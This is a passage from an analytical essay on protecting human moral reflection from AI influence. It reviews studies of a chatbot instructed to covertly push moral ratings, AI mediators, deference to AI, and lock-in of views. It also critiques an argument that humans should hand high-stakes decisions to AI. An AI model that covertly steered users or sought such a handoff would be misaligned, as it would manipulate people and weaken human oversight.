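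The 26 people in the analysis of upward pressure moved from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and to 4.67 at the follow-up. The 47 people in the analysis of downward pressure moved from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81.

The shift in ratings may reflect regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. A very high or very low rating is partly an accident of mood or attention, so the same person's next rating is usually less extreme. The main comparison does not rule this out. The average control rating hardly moved, but it combines high ratings, which would drift down, with low ones, which would drift up, and the two movements cancel.

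Teng and colleagues ran a better check in their supplement by splitting the control scenarios into those with first ratings above and below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly between the first and second rating, while the ratings under pressure did, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate change. But the controls chatted about pets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pressure from the effect of thinking about a scenario for five minutes, which might make anyone's judgement less extreme. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports substantial changes in moral judgement after AI counterarguments, but that experiment had no human arguer for comparison.

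The evidence that the change lasts is weaker. For the follow-up, Teng and colleagues compared the third rating only with the second. Over those two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly without any pressure, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as lasting persuasion, but it also means the gap between the two groups was closing. They do not report the decisive comparison, which is the change from first to third rating under pressure and in the split controls.

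If each person's ratings two weeks apart correlate at about 0.65, a rough calculation using the control average as the mean suggests that regression to the mean alone would lower 7.48 to about 6.81, which is the whole downward effect. Explaining the upward effect this way would require a correlation of about 0.33. That seems low for moral judgements, so the upward effect is harder to dismiss, although it rests on 26 people. Choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem, because regression would then have affected both directions alike.

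Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that discussed pets. This evidence is indirect, but the instructions clearly show that the persuasive chatbot was meant to hide which way it was pushing participants. The influence might have survived disclosure, as good arguments do, but participants had no chance to find out. A drafter need not wait for a better experiment to write a guarantee that requires an AI system to state any direction in which its instructions tell it to push. An inspector could enforce this by reading the instructions.

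### Mediators and questioners

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a divisive question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the group received the draft with the most predicted support. Members then criticized it and the model revised it. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

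Members of these groups did not talk to one another, so they could agree on a text without answering each other's objections. A statement that most people accept may reflect skilful drafting more than any change in what they think. A society might reasonably want such a tool for settling practical disputes, and a guarantee can permit it. But the tool's statements should not count as results of deliberation unless people have also argued about them.

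Some later work uses AI to prepare people for their own discussion instead of writing the group's conclusion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asked people questions, in a study of 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some talked with the chatbot, which was instructed to help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It did not supply facts, and told people who asked for them to look them up. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text.

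A language model scored the discussions for features such as the quality of justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had written alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not improve discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

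Chatbot users also reconsidered earlier. During those seven minutes, 30 per cent of them changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of the writers and 17 per cent of the video watchers. By the end of the discussion, the total amount and direction of change were about the same in every condition, which suggests that the chatbot did not steer people towards a particular answer.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Li and colleagues used the same language model as both questioner and judge, so the judge may have favoured the style of talk the questioner encouraged, although checks against a second model and human raters gave good results. Second, most of the differences in how people felt about their opponents had disappeared by the end of the discussion.

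An AI that asks questions is the best candidate for required access, along with a source of facts. It exercises people's ability to reason without supplying the conclusion, and it takes seven minutes. Its weakness is that questions can be used to argue for a position. Teng's chatbot also worked through questions and comparisons, in a tone its instructions called neutral. A system that keeps asking about the pain of pigs and never about farmers' livelihoods steers people toward a conclusion without asserting anything. An inspector would therefore have to read the questions as well as the instructions.

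### Users who ask for a verdict

Teng's participants did not ask for influence, but many people do. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to count such cases. They use the term "value judgment distortion potential" for conversations in which a user delegates moral judgements to the AI, which creates an opportunity for its values to override her own. They graded it on four levels:

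- None: the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.
- Mild: she occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the last word.
- Moderate: she regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, asking, for example, whether she is a good person.
- Severe: she hands over moral judgement systematically, saying perhaps that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

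A small model screened conversations from one week in December 2025, removing irrelevant ones and those in which users had malicious aims. A larger model graded the rest. Its grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare, but occurred in more than one in ten thousand conversations. In moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for the verdict and rarely disputed it. Most often they wanted a judgement on someone in their lives, such as a partner.

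Sharma and colleagues then looked for users whose judgements had actually departed from their own values, and found none. They found some users who had acted on false beliefs, as well as the ones who regretted messages they had sent. But their method could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognized it during the same conversation, so we can conclude very little from finding none.

Sharma and colleagues therefore counted deference, which means adopting a judgement because a trusted source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. A woman who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly gets the same grade whether she accepts a fair answer or a foolish one. They recognize that deference is not harmful in itself. A believer in Society D who trusted only her interpreter's guidance would also count as a severe case, though she would dispute that anything had gone wrong.

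### Whether a borrowed view counts

Even if what the AI says is true, it is unclear whether a moral view that someone holds on trust counts as the result of her own deliberation.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. Eleanor asks a friend whether it is wrong and believes her when she says yes, because the friend is usually reliable. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding can explain in her own words why an act is wrong and can reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Eleanor would have to ask her friend again if she were offered leather shoes. Hills holds that understanding matters for good character and for doing the right thing for the right reasons, so people have reason to work out moral questions themselves even when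 they could safely defer.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends deference. Zagzebski argues that a person is justified in treating someone else's belief as authoritative if she conscientiously judges that adopting it is more likely to lead her to the truth than working the question out herself, or that the resulting belief will better survive her own later reflection. The authority's belief then replaces her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A patient who follows an excellent doctor only when the advice matches her own guess will do no better than her guesses. Zagzebski thinks a self-governing person defers in this way, so deference can be a product of reflection.

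Many citizens of Society C may be reflecting well by Zagzebski's standard, but by Hills's standard only those who can explain their views are. Zagzebski and Hills disagree partly about whether someone can check a moral adviser's record. A patient can see whether she recovers, but a citizen has no such evidence that the AI's moral record is better than her own. She can ask whether its past advice still seems right to her, but by then the AI has helped shape her judgment.

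Hills's view has trouble with urgent cases. An employer who can't see what is wrong with how he treats his workers should take a wise friend's word for it now and understand why later. Most people already defer to others on some moral questions, such as the ethics of a medical procedure they know little about.

The collective effects of deference matter more for a guarantee. If everyone defers to the same source, nobody is in a position to notice its moral mistakes, even if each person had good grounds for deferring. Someone who accepts all of Zagzebski's account could still want many people to work things out for themselves.

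In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) try to define when relying on AI becomes a problem. They say belief offloading occurs when someone forms a belief because of an AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps it over time. They present no experiment. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, follows its suggestion of an expensive supermarket, and gradually comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops there.

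These conditions are too broad. A person meets all of them by hearing a sound argument from an AI, accepting it, acting on it and remembering it. If a good teacher takes the AI's place, anyone who learns from the teacher meets them too. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI generates the belief instead of passing on one that somebody holds, but a teacher with original ideas does that too. Their distinction between delegating and offloading is more useful. Someone who has an AI collect arguments and then decides for themselves is delegating. If they believe something mainly because the AI endorses it, or keep believing it because the AI keeps affirming it, they are offloading.

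An inspector could test for offloading when a model is updated. If an update reverses an AI's answer about eating meat without adding any new reason, and its users reverse their views too, they were offloading. Guingrich and colleagues note that most chatbot users rely on a few models, so an update could shift many people's beliefs in one direction. A defender of Zagzebski might say that users were right to follow the update, as patients are right to follow a doctor who changes a prescription. The test therefore detects dependence but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

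Forbidding people to defer to AI would require policing their thoughts, which the freedom condition rules out. A drafter could instead require AI systems to give reasons with any moral verdict, so that users can try to understand it, but this might increase deference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations without explanation had comparatively little effect on people's moral decisions, while recommendations with reasons had about as much effect as social pressure from other people. In interviews, many participants who had received reasons mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority and freedom from emotional bias. Some may have followed the reasons, and others may have taken the presence of reasons as a sign of expertise.

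### Handing over the decision

People become less willing to use AI as it gets closer to making the decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and gave each person three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared, one matched only the option, and one matched only the reasons. When asked which adviser they would consult about a dilemma, people most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option, perhaps because they wanted a challenge from someone who cared about the same things. For new tasks, 12 per cent would not consult any of the advisers, and 38 per cent would not let any of them act on their behalf.

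The tasks were hypothetical, but another study supports the same conclusion. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people viewed AI more favourably when its job was to check that others follow moral rules than when it was to make moral decisions.

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks that this reluctance is a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, argues roughly as follows:

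1. AI systems could far exceed people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and the coming period will require hard decisions quickly.
2. Every past society made grave moral errors, so ours probably does too. Most of the value the future could have depends on questions that philosophers have not settled, such as whether adding happy people makes the world better.
3. AI systems that reflect carefully and revise their values are more likely than people to answer these questions correctly. If there are no correct answers, they could still find a compromise that rates well on every reasonable moral view.
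4. Humans who merely consult such systems would do worse, because people ignore moral advice that is strange or costly, and that may be the advice they most need.
5. The loss of human control does not outweigh the gain. Most future minds will probably be digital, and humans may well neglect them.
6. So people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, once there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, reason well about philosophy, remain open to changing their values and have handled smaller decisions well.

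The third premise is the hardest to defend. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI systems surpass the best humans at philosophy. Philosophers can grade the quality of an argument, but they disagree about the conclusions, so a survey would not show that the systems' conclusions are true. The blogger also proposes asking the AI, once people have established its skill, whether a moral claim is objectively true or just something it endorses. This depends entirely on the earlier check of its skill. Wei Dai's complaint about viatopia also applies, since people disagree about which arguments are better.

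The fourth premise rests on an analogy with chess. If an amateur could veto Magnus Carlsen's moves, the play would get worse. But people know Carlsen is good because he wins, and moral decisions have no equivalent of winning. The premise also makes the handoff hard to explain, since people who ignore advice about wild animals are unlikely to give power to a system that will act on it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept that future generations will hold different values, and that rival groups might agree to let AI decide because each expects it to prove them right. But most of these groups would be mistaken, so they would be consenting to a result they had not foreseen.

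A critic of the fifth premise can say that digital minds, if any are conscious, need protection more than they need AI systems to rule. For example, laws protect children, who cannot vote. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly answer that people have a poor record of protecting those who have no power over them.

The post also discusses the fear that a handoff would lock in the AI's values. It recommends that, if the handoff comes early, people keep a legal way to take back control. That option would work only while enough people could still judge when to use it, and they would be out of practice. They would also be debating its use with systems that can out-argue world champions.

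People could continue to reflect freely and well after a handoff to AI systems, yet lose their influence over the largest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe, about which few people have strong wishes. This would preserve people's influence over ordinary life but end it almost everywhere else. A guarantee that protects influence has to forbid a handoff that nobody can reverse, but it could permit narrow ones. For example, voters let central banks set interest rates because parliament can change the bank's mandate. The post's comparison of a handoff to electing representatives supports this limit, since voters can remove their representatives.

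### Developers' rules as conditions

AI companies already publish rules on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its model, Claude, to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also tells Claude to encourage independent thinking, give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It considers relying on Claude acceptable if the person, on reflection, would endorse doing so.

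OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasizing certain viewpoints. The Model Spec permits general political persuasion but not manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

A drafter who borrowed Anthropic's rules would adopt the disclosure test and the later-self test for reliance. The later-self test is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a user would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's rule goes further by covering selective emphasis, which is exactly what the office uses when it steers a population with true and relevant arguments, so a court could use this rule against the office. But the rule concerns the model's own agenda, not the office's. Teng's chatbot was likewise following instructions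 that people had written. A legal version would have to cover the aims of whoever deploys the system.

Neither document limits how much or how fast an AI system may write, although its advantage over the debaters came from volume. Neither gives anyone a right of access. Each company can revise its own rules, and a user who thinks a model has broken them cannot complain to a court.

Anthropic's constitution also expresses the hope that Claude will be good according to a true, universal ethics if there is one, a passage Bentham's Bulldog cites with approval. A model could pursue this aim while leaving users to reach their own conclusions, as the constitution's rules on influence require. The aim and the rules would conflict if the model became confident in a moral view that most of its users rejected. The rules would then require it to argue openly and accept that people may not listen, which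 the case for handoff treats as the problem.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations from the month before Anthropic published this version, so repeating the count with the same method could show whether users now get fewer verdicts and more questions.

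## Protected diversity of views

In Society C, everyone consults an AI on moral questions. Even under the best rules on advice, its citizens might come to agree about nearly everything because they consult similar systems, and nobody would then be left to notice the systems' mistakes. A drafter can address this by protecting the range of views directly, so that the guarantee counts as kept only while a society contains enough serious disagreement for people to draw on when they reconsider their values.

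### Four things a society could keep diverse

Opinions are the easiest thing to count. An inspector could ask a sample of people how the law should punish murder and convert the answers into an effective number of opinions, which reflects how evenly people are spread across them. (It is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy of the shares.) Four opinions have an effective number of 4 if a quarter of the population holds each, but only about 1.2 if 97 per cent hold one and 1 per cent hold each of the others.

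A government could raise this number by paying speakers to defend views that nobody holds, or by having an AI system publish a thousand letters a day from imaginary dissidents. The number can also mislead without any fraud. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found an effective number of 6.23 metaphors. But 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the number fell to 1.86, because 85 per cent compared time to a river. A country could look diverse in the same way if its newspapers listed six views of punishment in every article.

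People who hold the same opinion can reason differently. One citizen may oppose eating meat because animals suffer and another because of scripture, but an opinion survey would record the same view for both. The inspector could ask for their reasons, or ask both about a new case, such as meat grown from cells without an animal, and see whether their answers differ. Schools could meet this requirement superficially by teaching each tradition for a week, leaving pupils able to recite several ways of reasoning but using only one.

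Communities are also fairly easy to count, at least those that run their own schools and courts or keep their own marriage customs. But a state could meet a quota of distinct communities by paying villages to keep up their costumes and festivals while the villagers get their views from the same feed as everyone else.

The last candidate is independent sources of judgement. A thousand commentators who have all read the same three books provide far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. If people estimate a quantity equally well and their errors have a pairwise correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a thousand commentators and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Ten newspapers with one owner, or ten AI advisers built on one underlying model, would satisfy a rule that only counted sources. On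 questions of value the inspector can't measure errors, since nobody has the answers, so she would have to trace who owns, trains and reads whom. This is harder than counting opinions, but it comes closest to the purpose of the guarantee, which is to catch mistakes that everyone shares.

### Mill, and Hong and Page

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument for protecting dissent. An opinion that people want to silence may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes that they can't be wrong. If the opinion is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. And if the prevailing view is wholly true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, forgetting first its grounds and then its meaning.

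Mill partly accepted staged dissent. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wanted teachers to invent them and supply the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He also insisted that people should hear arguments from those who believe them. These positions are consistent because a hired opponent can keep people aware of the reasons for a true belief but has little motive to discover that the belief is false. AI systems now make formidable devil's advocates, as they showed against champion debaters. Mill mainly opposed silencing, however, and requiring a state to preserve minority views when their holders are dying out or changing their minds goes further.

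The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a mathematical argument for diversity among problem solvers in 2004. Suppose four designs for a pension scheme are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can turn either of the two worst designs into the fourth, but she sees no way to improve the third. Bob can improve only the third, which he turns into the fourth. If each design is equally likely as a starting point, Ann scores 3.75 on average and Bob 2.75. Ten people who think exactly like Ann still score 3.75, because they all get stuck on the third design. Ann and Bob together always reach 4, because Bob can improve the design that Ann can't.

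Hong and Page's theorem generalizes the example. It assumes that:

- nobody ever makes a design worse, and each person stops where she can see no improvement;
- no single person always finds the best design;
- wherever one person gets stuck short of the best, somebody in the population can go further;
- exactly one type of person has the highest average score.

In a very large pool of people from this population, a large enough group chosen at random will do better than an equally large group of the highest scorers. In a pool that large, the highest scorers are all copies of the single best type, while the random group includes someone who can make progress wherever the others get stuck.

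The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem nearly restates its assumptions, and called the arguments fundamentally flawed and a misuse of mathematics. The able group loses because the theorem makes its members identical, and the diverse group wins because the assumptions guarantee that someone can get past every difficulty. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem, describing her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, although it values her discussion of the role of random selection. Romaniega (2023) sides with the critics and says that the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem to argue for democracy, misstates its hypotheses.

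For a guarantee about values, the assumption that everyone ranks the designs in the same way matters more than any of the others. It means that Ann can see the fourth design is better as soon as Bob produces it. But people who disagree about values often disagree about which design is better. If Ann thinks the third design is just and the fourth is theft, Bob's contribution starts an argument that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem gives some support to diversity when people share an aim and need ways to reach it, but much less when they are choosing the aim.

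### When less communication helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a group can settle on the wrong answer because its members share information too well. In his example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, which they understand completely, and a new one that may be better or worse. Only trials of the new treatment produce new information. A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only C and D try the new one. The new treatment is actually better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

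In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman works out what happens when all four people hear both results. The example extends easily to a ring in the order A, C, B, D, where people hear only from their two neighbours. C and D are then opposite each other and don't learn each other's results.

| Researcher | Belief before the trials | After, if everyone hears everything | After, in the ring |
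|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

With full communication, everyone falls below 0.5 and the group permanently stops trying the new treatment. In the ring, D keeps trying it. Three encouraging results in a row would bring B back above 0.5, and B's trials would then reach C. The ring offers only modest protection, because one more discouraging result would make D stop too. It would also have failed if C and D had been neighbours.

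Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations on each of several networks. Rings found the better treatment more often than networks in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that rings help only when the treatments are hard to tell apart. Zollman's treatments had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. When the better treatment's rate was 0.51, the ring's advantage for ten researchers shrank to less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 and above it was zero. Large groups also gained little from a ring. At Zollman's original rates, a fully connected group of 100 found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. A ring of 100 always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

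Moral questions might well fall in the narrow range where the ring helps. They are difficult, and if whole societies are the experimenters, each trying out a way of life, there are few experimenters and each trial is slow. But societies that try different family laws may disagree about which outcome counts as a success, whereas a doctor can count recoveries. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a group can avoid settling too early without anyone ignoring good data, for instance if some members are stubborn or keep exploring the less promising option. A drafter should prefer that remedy, since it would be strange for a guarantee of reflection to restrict what people may hear. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters for hard problems and not for easy ones, and warns that some ways of preserving it are likely to polarize a community.

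Research on group discussion gives a reason to take that warning seriously. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" holds that people who discuss a question tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments offered support the same side, and people who want the others' approval shift towards the favoured view. Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change and affirmative action. The groups from the two cities moved further apart, and views within each group became more alike.

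Separation can therefore increase the differences between communities while reducing them inside each one, and the result might look like healthy diversity in a national survey. Sunstein still sees value in separate discussion, since people of low status may develop views among themselves that they would never voice in mixed groups, but they need to meet the others afterwards.

### Whether AI narrows the range

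*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how an AI adviser that starts with no bias could still lead a population to a false belief. Each person gathers some evidence about an unknown quantity and tells the AI what she thinks. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as fresh evidence, although it already includes her own view. She becomes more confident and tells the AI, which passes her added confidence on to the others.

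Qiu and colleagues prove that a group made up of people and one AI reaches the truth if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is at most 1, and is certain to miss it if the product is larger. Here *N* is the number of people plus the AI, *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, the group misses the truth if both weights are slightly above 0.1. The proof assumes that nobody ever corrects for counting the same evidence more than once, and it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

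They looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured their diversity. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. In a stricter analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity shifted downwards after updates, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant.

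Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, because something else on the site may have changed around those dates. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who asks only about tax may have unusual religious views.

The evidence is stronger that AI help narrows what people write. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones. Each writer gained from the help, so none had a reason to refuse it for the sake of variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI help reduces variety in wording and meaning and steers writers towards viewpoints the model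 favours.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) examines how AI suggestions steer writers. It draws on 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media's effect on society while an assistant suggested text at the cursor, and on interviews with 19 writers as they watched replays of their own sessions. Suggestions usually appeared after a two-second pause, often before writers had finished thinking of their own points, and the writers then judged and elaborated on the AI's idea. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers felt fully in control. Because the researchers had instructed the assistant, which used a GPT-3-based model, to take sides, the experiment shows how AI can influence writers but provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary products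 do so.

Researchers also dispute whether the models all say the same thing. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do, and called this an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. They also object that Jiang and colleagues judged similarity against answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Yet 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in reply to the same question also passed the threshold for convergence. The answers that Jiang and colleagues studied passed it two or three times as often, so this objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also say "river".

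To find out whether AI was narrowing a society's views, an inspector would need to compare them with views formed without AI. She could regularly ask a random group of citizens to think through a question without AI and compare the range of their answers with everyone else's. This would become harder each year, because people who grew up with AI advice would still be influenced by it when they answered without it.

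The obvious rule for a drafter is to limit the share of moral advice that may come from any one underlying model. Giving each citizen a personal adviser would be a poor substitute, because, as Qiu and colleagues observe, it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and in their model lock-in can occur however few people are involved. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of models' answers, so suppliers could make some improvement with little effort, though the menus of metaphors are a reason to check what such a gain consists of.

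### Communities that discourage questioning

Diversity conflicts with reflection when a community would rather its members did not question much. The political theorist William Galston argues that liberalism has always contained both aims. According to *Two Concepts of Liberalism in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence*, he describes one strand as centred on autonomy, with its "sustained rational examination of self, others, and social practices", and the other as centred on diversity. A review of his work in The Christian Century traces the diversity strand to the period after the Reformation, when the aim was to stop citizens killing one another. Galston sides with diversity and thinks a liberal state should make room for communities that are neither liberal nor democratic.

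The U.S. Supreme Court faced the conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a conservative Mennonite church, withdrew their 14- and 15-year-olds after the eighth grade because they believed high school was contrary to their religion. The community continued to train the children for farm and household life. The Court ruled that the fathers' religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in further schooling. According to the encyclopedia article *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Justice White agreed but found the case much closer than the Chief Justice did, because many Amish children leave the faith as adults and must then live in the wider world. Justice Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children had rights too and that the Court should consider what they wanted.

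Society D, which lives by inherited religious authority, raises the same problem at the scale of a country. Its children hear little about other ways of life, and only a few adults leave. An enforcer could preserve it as it is, open it to other ways of life, or require only that people be able to leave.

Liberals who care most about autonomy would open up Society D by teaching its children about other ways of life, preferably through people who live them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, writing about *Yoder*, argued that a child has a right to an open future, so adults must not close off her options before she can choose among them. Parents in Society D have a serious objection. Their faith teaches that it is not optional, so a school that presents it as one option among many contradicts it.

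Communitarians emphasize that some goods exist only when people share them. The philosopher Charles Taylor defended Quebec's language laws because they aim to ensure that future generations will include French speakers, which a neutral policy of individual choice may fail to do. Each person who leaves a small community makes it a little harder for the others to stay. A drafter who wants to protect the means of reflection can add that a lost way of life is hard to revive, as is whatever its members understood. This is a strong argument for giving such communities land, money and their own schools, but a much weaker one for limiting what members may hear or ask. The philosopher Will Kymlicka likewise accepts many protections for a minority against outsiders but rejects restrictions that the group imposes on its own members.

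Traditionalists deny that Society D lacks reflection. Edmund Burke held that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what many generations have stored up. Alasdair MacIntyre argues that all reasoning takes place within some tradition, and that a tradition's rationality shows in how its members deal with its failures over time. Traditionalists can cite the fact that Society D's interpreters have reversed themselves on serious matters as evidence of this rationality. But MacIntyre also thinks that a tradition in crisis may have to learn from a rival that explains the failure better, which requires some members who know the rival well, almost as a second first language. So even on a traditionalist's own terms, Society D has a reason to let some of its people study other ways of life in depth.

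The remaining option is a right of exit. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a minimal version, in which a community may live as it likes as long as it does not stop people from leaving. Galston also requires that people know alternatives exist, can assess them, are free of brainwashing, and are able to take part in some other way of life. Susan Moller Okin objected that exit is often hardest for those with most reason to want it, such as girls with little schooling who marry young and would lose their families by leaving. Society D passes Kukathas's test but fails Galston's first condition, and perhaps the others.

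Galston's version looks like the best rule for a guarantee made to human beings rather than to their communities. It requires Society D to let children learn, before adulthood, about other ways of life and gain enough skills to live one, but not to encourage doubt. The state could pay for housing and training for those who leave. This opens the community a little, so traditionalists will not regard it as neutral. It may also shrink the community considerably. The review *After Autonomy* objects that Galston all but ignores the "self-subverting forces unleashed by liberalism", and these would affect a small religious society beside a rich and entertaining neighbour. The inspector could learn something from the number of people who leave, but a low number is ambiguous, as it was for the citizens who never asked for a review of their laws.

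### When a question has been answered

Few people think a state should recruit defenders of slavery to keep opinion varied. Mill expected more and more doctrines to pass beyond dispute as humanity improved. He thought this both inevitable and indispensable, though he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the lost debate. In the models, permanent disagreement is also harmful. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can keep a group exploring long enough to benefit, but that with both, disagreement lasts indefinitely and the group never converges on the truth. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn of the harm when a community is slow to agree on a successful theory.

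Protection for a view should probably be able to end, but some kinds of protection can end while others continue. The freedom condition already forbids punishing people for their thoughts, including the thought that slavery was right. A subsidy for a view can lapse when hardly anyone finds the view worth defending. The arguments for it should stay in libraries and lessons, because a generation that has never encountered them won't recognize them when someone makes them in another form.

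An answer can also stop being right. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil observe in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that if everyone takes the best current action, a society will be slower to learn that circumstances have changed. An inheritance rule that is fair when people live for eighty years might be unjust if they lived for three hundred, and a community that had never adopted the rule would probably be the first to notice.

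Deciding who can declare a question answered is harder. Aristotle's fellow citizens would have confidently declared slavery acceptable, and they would have been wrong. Before a question is closed, a drafter could require that communities have reached the same answer without copying one another, and that people who believe the objections have been heard. Greek cities with slaves might have claimed to meet the first requirement, since their neighbours had slaves too. The second would have been harder to meet, because the slaves would have had to be heard.

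## Time and shelter from competition

A community can give up its own way of thinking because its neighbours are richer or better armed. Suppose Society A, which bans enhancement and AI advice on moral questions, borders a country that lets AI systems run its factories and army. The citizens of Society A keep their right to think and vote. But every year their ministers report that they are falling further behind, and eventually they revise their values and vote to copy their neighbour, mostly out of fear.

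A drafter who thinks this breaks the guarantee needs a condition about time and competition. For example, the guarantee could count as kept only if people have enough time to deliberate and their conclusions do not depend on who is winning the competition for wealth and power in the meantime.

### Alice, Bob and their AI systems

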